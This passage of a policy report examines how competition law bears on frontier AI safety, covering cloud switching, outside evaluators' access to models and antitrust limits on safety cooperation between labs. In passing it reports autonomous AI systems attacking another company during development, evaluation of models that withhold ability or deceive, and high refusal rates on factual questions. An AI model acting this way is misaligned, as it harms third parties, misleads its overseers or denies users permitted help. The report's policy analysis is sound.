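Other duties do not cover cloud services. The interoperability duty behind the Android decision covers only operating systems and virtual assistants, and the duty to offer fair terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. Nothing in the DMA clearly requires AWS to make its proprietary databases work elsewhere or to share scarce AI chips fairly among labs.

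The Commission opened a third investigation into this gap in November 2025, and Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports that it is still under way. The investigation could lead to new or revised duties for cloud providers, so it is a safety organisation's best opportunity to propose terms on security or customer checks.

The DMA also protects only users in the EU. Mistral could rely on the new duties, but an American lab that signs a contract with an American cloud provider for data centres in the United States probably could not.

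### Switching rules in the EU and the UK

The EU Data Act has applied to cloud providers of every size since September 2025. Providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, they can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027 they can't charge for the switch, including for transferring data out. They can still charge their costs for moving data between two clouds that a customer uses in parallel, and the largest labs tend to use clouds this way.

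Providers of basic computing and storage must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results on the new service. Providers of more advanced services must offer open interfaces and export data in a common format.

Two limits make the Act less useful to frontier labs. The ban on charges and the duty to help with equivalent results don't apply to services that a provider has largely custom-built for one customer and doesn't sell from its catalogue. A giant training cluster may well fit that description. The Act also still allows early termination penalties, so a lab that has committed billions to one cloud provider still owes the money if it leaves.

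In the UK, the CMA finished a market investigation of cloud services in July 2025. AWS and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of customer spending on cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched each year. The CMA's inquiry group found that transfer fees and technical barriers made switching harder, and that Microsoft's software licences put rival clouds at a disadvantage. The group imposed no remedies itself but recommended that the CMA consider investigating both companies under the newer "strategic market status" regime. Under that regime, the CMA can set and adjust conduct rules for each company's cloud services only after designating the company as having that status in cloud services, so a lab's lawyer would need to check the CMA's case register for a designation before relying on such rules.

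### What a switch might cost

Suppose a European lab wants to move all its work to another cloud. The example assumes:

- 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data and a transfer fee of $0.05 per gigabyte
- 40 engineers working for nine months, each costing $400,000 a year
- two months in which the lab pays for both clouds, at an extra $20 million a month.

The last column of the table assumes that better interoperability halves the engineering work and saves one month of double payment.

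| Cost | With transfer fees | Without transfer fees | No fees and better interoperability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | $0.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| Engineering | $12 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| Paying for both clouds | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Total | $52.5 million | $52 million | $26 million |

Abolishing the fee saves less than 1 per cent, and the largest clouds have offered to waive it for departing customers since 2024. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so the fee for moving it is only $100. Software written for one provider's chips and services is a much bigger obstacle to switching.

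Suppose the provider threatens to withdraw a $40 million discount unless the lab launches a model before it has finished testing, and another cloud would match the discount. If a move to that cloud costs $52 million, the lab's cheapest way to refuse is to stay and lose the $40 million. If a move costs $26 million, the lab can refuse more cheaply by leaving, so the provider has less reason to make the threat. Cheaper switching therefore helps a lab keep control of its release dates, but refusing may still be expensive.

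Lower switching costs can also undermine a cautious provider, because they give careless labs as much freedom to leave as careful ones. Suppose the provider requires a lab to verify everyone who uses a model with strong hacking skills, and the lab expects to lose $40 million in sales as a result. The lab will comply if switching clouds costs $52 million, but at $26 million it will save money by moving to a provider that doesn't require verification.

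If the lab also owed $200 million in unspent commitments, it would stay in both cases. An authority that made switching technically easier but left those commitments in place would change very little for such a lab.

Legislators could keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm by requiring every cloud provider to run the same checks, so that customers could not avoid them by switching providers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers.

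### Refusing access on safety grounds

A gatekeeper may restrict interoperability under Article 6(7) only through measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the integrity of its operating system, assistant or features, and it must justify them. In its March 2025 decision on Apple's devices, the Commission read this exception narrowly. Lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as additional grounds for refusal, and Apple could not exclude other companies merely because it did not trust them. Wolters Kluwer argues that the Android certification scheme contradicts that decision, but the Commission may think that agents that operate other apps are more dangerous than the headphones and watches in the Apple case.

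Cloud providers have more freedom. The DMA doesn't require AWS or Azure to accept a new customer, so an outsider seeking to overturn a refusal would normally need an abuse-of-dominance case. An authority would have to prove dominance and abuse before the provider had to justify itself. But where a DMA duty applies, Article 8 requires the gatekeeper to show that it complies.

| Refusal | Is it likely to be lawful? | Who has to prove what |
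|---|---|---|
| Google denies screen automation to an assistant that fails a published test for prompt injection | Yes | Google must show that the test is objective and applies equally |
| Google denies it because the developer is new and unknown | No | Google must show a specific risk |
| Google denies it because the model gives advice on making weapons | Unclear, since the phone itself is not at risk | Google must link the danger to the certification criteria |
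| AWS turns away a new customer that fails an identity check | Usually | An authority must first show dominance and abuse |
| Azure suspends a customer that is using its servers for hacking | Yes, if the response is proportionate | Microsoft must show that its termination terms are proportionate |
| AWS keeps a departing lab's data because the new host has poor security | Probably not | AWS must find a legal basis for the delay |

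The last refusal is the most troubling for safety, since the data might include the weights of a dangerous model. The Data Act requires security during the transfer, but gives the old provider no general right to judge the new one. Any check on the new host's security therefore has to come from the lab, the host itself or a regulator. If a regulator has restricted a model under the AI Act, a gatekeeper can cite that restriction when refusing, which is legally much safer than relying on its own opinion of a competitor's product.

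## Getting safety evaluators access to frontier models

Outside evaluators normally need a lab's permission to test a frontier model before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to the API that customers use. Competition law could change this in a few situations, but how much it would help depends on the kind of access evaluators need.

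### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how far a tester can see into a model. With "black-box" access, the tester asks questions and reads the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to retrain it, and "white-box" access removes most of the remaining limits. The table breaks down these levels and also covers work inside the lab.

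| Access | What the tester can do | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Question the released model with its safeguards on | Harmful answers that any user could get |
| Interface with safeguards off | Question a version without safety training or filters | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Raw reasoning | Read the model's working as well as its answer | Whether it failed at a task or held back; signs of deception |
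| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data | Abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out |
| Weights and internal activity | Inspect and alter the calculations inside the model | Hidden behaviour that questions and answers miss |
| Work inside the lab | Study unfinished versions and monitoring records, and talk to staff | Risks that arise before release, and gaps in the lab's own controls |

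If a public model refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The difference matters because someone who finds a way around the refusal could obtain whatever knowledge the model has.

Asking questions alone is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, but a product with millions of users would produce it every day. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each next word, and so estimate the risk without waiting for the answer to appear.

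Evaluators at any level of access are limited by how much time they have. According to Charnock and colleagues, those given three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and find only the obvious problems. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

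Even a long test of the finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an incident earlier that year, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose during development, so nobody could have caught it by testing the version OpenAI planned to release.

### What labs grant now

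Labs have gradually widened access. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let the non-profit evaluator METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

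That autumn, the first "embedded" evaluators began work inside labs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" and said METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR sent six people and Anthropic gave them office space and company equipment, but that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

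Sam Altman had promised employee-like access at OpenAI too, but the pilot that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November is narrower. It covers four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published their terms:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It may publicly report any refusal to confirm.
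- Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models and their raw reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can talk freely only to approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

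These terms are much better than a week of access to a finished model, but no law required them, so a lab can end the arrangement or decline to renew it after an unfavorable report. Evaluators who depend on the lab's money could lose their funding as well as their access. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A legal right of access would make it safer for evaluators to publish unfavorable findings.

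### Contract terms that restrict testing

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse-engineer the service. In 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access over an alleged breach of these terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and harmful requests, such as those about self-harm. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers were also using Anthropic's coding tools in the run-up to GPT-5.

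OpenAI defended the comparisons as standard industry practice. Anthropic largely accepted that point, and TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* reports that Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

The exception was sensible, but Anthropic alone decided what it covered. A safety test can also help a competitor, because a lab that learns where a rival's model refuses too often can use the result to improve its own. An independent evaluator with no products should be in a safer position, but some evaluators do sell products. Apollo, for example, sells a monitoring tool, and a lab that offers something similar could call Apollo a competitor under a clause like Anthropic's.

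Consumer law may deal with some of these clauses more easily than competition law. In 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews of its products. The state's attorney general had argued that the wording was deceptive, and did not have to prove that the company was dominant. An official who finds a similar ban in a lab's terms could try the same approach first.

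Labs also restrict the evaluators they invite in. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded reviewers would carry secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two labs at once, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). If the ban covered whole organisations, METR could no longer work at both companies or compare four labs in one report. Competition law is better suited to such restrictions than to a plain refusal of access. There are few qualified evaluators, so a powerful lab that signed several of them to exclusive contracts could leave its rivals without credible tests. Requiring separate teams for each lab would protect secrets with much less harm.

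### Limited releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had hacking abilities that threatened cybersecurity worldwide. It gave a preview to a small group of mostly American companies so they could fix flaws in their software before a wider release. European governments complained. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access, while OpenAI was sharing its cybersecurity model with the Commission's AI Office. National cybersecurity agencies in Europe also felt excluded, according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*.

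The complaints in these accounts came from public bodies that wanted to protect their countries' computer systems and assess the model's risks. None came from an excluded company relying on competition law. An excluded security company would have had a more conventional competition case, since its rivals could offer customers a tool that it couldn't buy.

The US government also influenced who got access. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, and Anthropic reportedly told the Commission to ask the US government for permission, according to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing in early June to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access. A US export-control directive then led Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, which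 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes as the same underlying model with more safeguards. On 26 June Anthropic said the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. More than 100 would get it, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026).

A competition authority can't do much about export controls. If US law forbids Anthropic to supply a foreign organisation, a European order to give that organisation access would force Anthropic to break one law or the other. Any access order should therefore exempt supplies that export controls prohibit, and require the lab to apply for a licence where one is available.

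### When a lab buys its testers

Early in 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes tools for red-teaming AI applications. OpenAI said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used the tools. It promised to keep Promptfoo open source under its current licence and continue supporting existing customers, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

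That promise covers the risk that OpenAI might stop serving companies that build on rival models. It doesn't clearly cover what Promptfoo learns from its customers. A testing firm may know exactly where a competitor's model fails, and its new owner could use that information in sales or training. An authority with jurisdiction over such a deal could require an information firewall and a fixed period of equal support for every developer's models.

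OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* notes that Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down and later became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. If the sale had gone ahead, OpenAI would have owned a company its main rival had helped fund, and other labs might have lost access to Goodfire's methods. At that price, the parties would almost certainly have had to notify the US authorities.

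Selling an evaluator to a buyer that trains no frontier models is less of a problem. Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reported that Beacon bought the red-teaming firm Haize Labs in September 2026 and planned to use its skills at 45 software companies. Outsiders may find it harder to hire the firm, but its new owner has no frontier model to favour.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could raise a similar question. Hugging Face has held early talks with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators, and Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so after the purchase Hugging Face's parent would have a financial interest in the results. Anthropic would then have to decide whether its rule applies to parent companies.

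### Testing a refusal-of-access claim

Suppose a non-profit evaluator asks a lab for two months of access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and the lab refuses. To win a claim for abuse of dominance, the evaluator would have to get through five steps.

Companies pay for testing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But when a lab hires an evaluator, the lab is the customer, and competition law rarely requires customers to hire a particular supplier. An evaluator refused access would have a stronger case if it showed that it sells safety ratings to businesses or insurers and needs access to the model to produce them. A charity that publishes its findings for free would struggle to make this case, because it's hard to identify a market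 that the refusal harms.

Most labs don't compete with independent evaluators to sell safety ratings, so they gain no customers by keeping an evaluator out. They may want to avoid embarrassment, but that isn't a harm to competition. OpenAI's position is a little different, at least for tests of AI applications, because it is buying a testing business.

The lab is probably not dominant if the market is for models in general, because there are eight developers at the frontier. The evaluator could argue for a narrower market, because no other company's model is a substitute when the task is to test this one. It would rely on *Kodak* (1992), in which independent repair firms sued after Kodak stopped selling them parts for its copiers. The US Supreme Court let the case go to trial even though Kodak faced plenty of competition in selling copiers. Later courts have read the decision narrowly and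 have been most receptive to such claims where customers couldn't have known about the restriction when they bought the product. A lab that publishes its terms in advance can therefore argue that its case is different.

An evaluator's strongest argument under the strict *Bronner* test is that access is indispensable. Evaluators can't use the public interface to see what a model can do without its safeguards, and nobody but the developer can supply an unreleased model. The looser *Android Auto* test for open platforms might cover a public API, but not a private arrangement with a few chosen testers.

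**Does security justify the refusal?** Charnock and colleagues warn that deep access carries risks, because word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and someone who tests several labs' models may pass on what they learn. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, having testers work on site and limiting each tester to what the task requires. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes special hardware and a controlled interface that would let testers study a model's internal signals without seeing its weights. A lab that already admits METR can't easily argue that safe access is impossible, but it could still argue that the evaluator it turned away has poor security, or that its own staff can supervise only a few outside teams at once.

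The claim would probably fail at the second or third step, however useful the test would be. It would be much stronger if a dominant lab had sold API access to a commercial testing firm for two years, then bought one of the firm's rivals and suspended the firm's account, citing the clause against competing products. Internal emails might also show that managers wanted the testing firm's customers. In that case, the lab would be competing in an existing market, would have ended a profitable arrangement as the ski company did in *Aspen Skiing*, and would have supplied the same access safely before. The testing firm might well win, but it would probably get back only its API account, not early access or a model with its safeguards off.

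### Adding evaluators to an order made for other reasons

An evaluator has a better chance of benefiting from an access order that an authority is already making to help a lab's competitors. The authority has then established its jurisdiction and the harm, so the evaluator only needs a place on the list of beneficiaries. Suppose an authority finds that a dominant developer gives favoured partners early access to its models and makes rival software companies wait. It orders equal access, and could add:

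> The company will give each vetted evaluator access to a model as soon as any other outside organisation gets it, and on terms at least as favourable. It will not treat good-faith testing, or publication of the results, as a breach of its terms, and will not use an evaluator's test material to train its models. It may ask for up to 30 days to fix a flaw before publication, and may remove trade secrets from the results but not unfavourable findings. If it suspends an evaluator's account, it will send its reasons to the authority within one business day.

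The authority would have to connect this clause to competition. It could argue that business customers need independent evaluation results to choose between models, and that evaluators can check whether rivals get the same model as the favoured partners. Evidence that customers use such results would help a great deal.

The sentence about test material protects the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as labs do, because without it people can't fully trust the evaluators' independence or results. A lab that saw the questions could train its next model to pass them. The 30-day period meets a reasonable request from labs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's own principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication.

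An equal-treatment clause would give evaluators only the access that the developer gives someone else. If launch partners receive a model six weeks early, evaluators would too, which is more than the Code of Practice's 20 business days. But commercial partners rarely need a model without safeguards, and almost none receive the weights, so the clause would seldom give evaluators either. To require more access, the authority would have to show that deeper testing was necessary to cure the harm it had found, and it would rarely have that evidence.

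Someone other than the lab must also decide who counts as a vetted evaluator, because a lab could choose the most lenient ones. Leaving the choice to evaluators' own associations is not ideal either. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which campaigns for independent evaluation, share funders and have personal ties to one another and to the labs. Such ties don't prove that the testing is biased, and people with relevant experience will often have worked at a lab. But the ties are a good reason to require evaluators to disclose their funding and recent employers.

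A government body could vet evaluators, though it may not be neutral. The White House asked officials at the US centre for AI safety, part of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). To reduce the risk of political selection, a competition authority could publish its criteria, accept any organisation that meets them and give rejected applicants a right of appeal.

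### Routes built for the purpose

Legislators and researchers have designed other routes with outside scrutiny in mind.

| Route | Who benefits | What they can get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition order | Evaluators that the order covers | The access that other outsiders get | Depends on an unrelated competition case |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | The model, by API or other technical means, and source code | Outsiders can't apply for access as of right |
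| EU Digital Services Act | Vetted researchers | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Covers the service's data, not the model |
| Safe harbour | Anyone who tests in good faith | Protection from lawsuits and account bans | Gives no access beyond what the tester already has |

Article 92 of the AI Act is the most powerful legal tool for getting evaluators access. It lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, such as large-scale harm to public safety. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The lab has to provide access even if nobody has shown that it is dominant or has harmed competition, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a lab that refuses.

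The Mythos preview exposed a weakness in the Act. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market and exempts research and testing before that point. A lab that offers a dangerous model only to American partners can argue that the Commission has no right to examine it. European officials would then have to negotiate for access, as they did in May 2026.

The Code of Practice also calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the results. The AI Office could adopt a scale like this in guidance, so that evaluators could request a specific level of access when they negotiate with a lab.

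Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers who study systemic risks. A national regulator vets each applicant. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and make their results freely available. If the Commission designated a chatbot's search service, researchers could request data on what it shows people about suicide or elections, but they couldn't use the Act to demand the model's weights. The Act may be most useful to a competition authority as a source of wording for an access order, since its vetting criteria would need few changes. The authority might drop the requirement to belong to a research organisation so that commercial testers could qualify.

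Safe harbours address a smaller problem that affects many more people. Researchers who try to make a public model misbehave may break the lab's terms and lose their accounts, or even risk a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues' *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that labs promise not to sue good-faith researchers under computer-hacking or copyright law if the researchers follow the lab's published rules for reporting flaws. It also proposes that labs promise to try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, to offer an appeals process and to restore accounts suspended by mistake.

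Both promises are voluntary, and the lab writes the rules that researchers must follow. A legislature could make the promises compulsory and let an independent body hear the appeals. Until then, a safety organisation that only needs to test released models should ask the lab for these promises in writing before it starts. One that needs an unreleased model with its safeguards off should focus on the AI Act, where it can offer the Commission its expertise, and use a competition case if one arises.

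## Deciding which safety agreements between labs are lawful

Labs can also agree on safety measures without an order from an authority. Because labs compete, their agreements must comply with the laws against collusion, mainly section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU treaty. If an agreement breaks these laws, US customers can sue for three times their losses, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But a lawyer who is too cautious may stop two labs' security teams from warning each other about an attack.

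### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

US courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, meaning that the agreement itself is the offence. Examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition, the defendants can't plead good intentions, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

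Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, usually in three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendants must then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the choice of standard often decides the outcome.

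A restriction that would be illegal by itself can qualify for the rule of reason if it is an "ancillary restraint", meaning one that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Suppose two labs test each other's unreleased models and promise not to disclose the results before launch. Neither would hand over a model without that promise, so the promise is probably ancillary. A promise to postpone both launches is harder to defend, because the labs could run the tests without it.

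### Public safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence even under the rule of reason. Congress had already chosen competition, and the Court wrote that exceptions for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

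The engineers argued that competition makes people careless, which is essentially the argument in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. A US court would not accept this defence from labs, even if it were sound. Labs can use safety only as part of an argument about competition. For instance, they could argue that a shared test gives customers comparable results, so labs compete harder on safety.

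EU law leaves more room. Article 101(3) permits an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restriction is indispensable to the benefit.
4. The companies still face competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, and buyers also saved on electricity. A US court would probably have refused to count the environmental benefit.

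The Commission's 2023 guidelines limit how far companies can rely on benefits to society to justify an agreement. The people who benefit must overlap substantially with the product's customers, and the benefit must be large enough to compensate those customers for the harm. A safety agreement between labs might pass, because AI models are so widely used that their customers make up much of the public a disaster would hurt. But companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the four conditions, and they bear the burden of proof if it is challenged.

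### Collusion between carmakers over cleaner engines

Carmakers have twice settled cases in which the authorities accused them of working together to hold back technology that protected the public.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over devices that reduce smog. Under a 1955 agreement, each company could use the others' patents on these devices without paying royalties, so none could gain an advantage by inventing a better one. The government alleged that the companies had also agreed not to install certain devices before set dates, and had told California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers, the companies fitted exhaust controls to their 1966 models.

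The companies settled later that year without admitting guilt. The court's decree banned agreements to delay the devices, made the companies license their patents free of charge and restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

The European case concerned a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed at regular technical meetings on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. In doing so, each assured the others that it would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so existed. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

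Both cases began with the kind of technical cooperation that safety specialists want from labs. An official can tell harmful cooperation from useful cooperation partly by asking whether the agreement sets a minimum or a maximum. An agreement that each lab will test for at least 30 days leaves a careful lab free to test for longer, while an agreement that 30 days is enough might discourage it from doing so. Labs have a reason to prefer the second kind, because they have to pay for safeguards that most customers don't notice, and no lab wants a rival to show that better ones are possible. A joint statement from labs that some safeguard isn't feasible before a given date deserves the same suspicion as the carmakers' statement to California.

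The Commission also told the carmakers which cooperation it considered harmless, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue, talks about the fluid's quality, and joint development of dosing software. The equivalents for labs would be a common format for incident reports and shared software for running tests.

### Five kinds of agreement between labs

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the US | Likely treatment in the EU | What would raise the risk |
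|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason, low risk | Normally lawful | Including prices, customers' plans or launch dates |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason, low risk for released models and moderate for unreleased ones | Normally lawful | Letting product teams see the results |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason, low to moderate risk | Normally lawful if open and voluntary | Promising not to exceed the standard, or shutting out a rival |
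| Shared release conditions | Uncertain | Probably needs Article 101(3) | Deciding together whether each model may launch |
| An agreed slowdown | Probably illegal per se | Needs Article 101(3), with difficulty | Having no end date or specific danger |

Labs already share some threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have been more hesitant about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony from the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Labs could usefully warn each other by sharing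 account details, network origins and scrambled copies of prompts, none of which would help them fix prices.

In the best-known joint test, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests the labs may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would also show each lab what its rival was about to sell. That risk is smaller if the testers work apart from product staff and do not learn the launch date.

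Standards are usually lawful, but companies have misused them. In the 1970s, people connected with the leading maker of a boiler safety device used an engineering society's safety committee to suggest that a new competitor's device was dangerous. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI standards body could cause similar harm if the largest labs wrote a test that only their models could pass, or that only companies with their budgets could afford to run.

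Release conditions go further, because a lab that agrees to them gives up some of its freedom to decide when to sell. A legally safer version would let a lab release a model that failed the agreed test but not advertise it as having passed. Customers could then see which models passed, and the lab would still decide when to release.

An agreement to slow down most resembles the classic offence of restricting output. Felstead thinks an agreement to pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but acknowledges that a court could easily see it as a limit on output. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A lab can lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but the promise to assist is riskier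 because the other project would presumably have to agree to the help. According to Just Security, labs might also break the law by coordinating to release dangerous models only to trusted partners, even though each could lawfully do this alone.

### The slowdown dispute of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation.

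The next day OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Lehane compared this work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The comparison is only partly apt, because the Federal Aviation Administration helps to run the programmes in which much of that cooperation takes place in the United States.

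On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this reduced the value of customers' subscriptions. They want triple damages and an injunction. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, so that conduct would have been hard to challenge.

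The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance, and they argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk. They don't claim the safety concerns are false, and under *Professional Engineers* they don't need to, because sincere concern would not excuse an agreement to restrict output.

Their case has several weak points:

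- They have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Under *Twombly* (2007), similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Executives who support the same idea in public may each be stating an opinion.
- Lehane confirmed that the labs were cooperating on safety, which could mean sharing threat information and need not involve any delay.
- The plaintiffs must show that a lab held something back because of the agreement. A lab that kept releasing models at its usual pace would have a good answer.
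- Even if a lab did delay a model, it would be hard to calculate how much less a monthly subscription was worth as a result.

The plaintiffs' best hope is probably to survive a motion to dismiss and then obtain the labs' internal messages, which might show whether anyone agreed on dates. There was no public sign of a ruling by early December 2026. Labs can reduce their exposure to similar claims by recording each decision to delay a model, with reasons that don't depend on what rivals will do.

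### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

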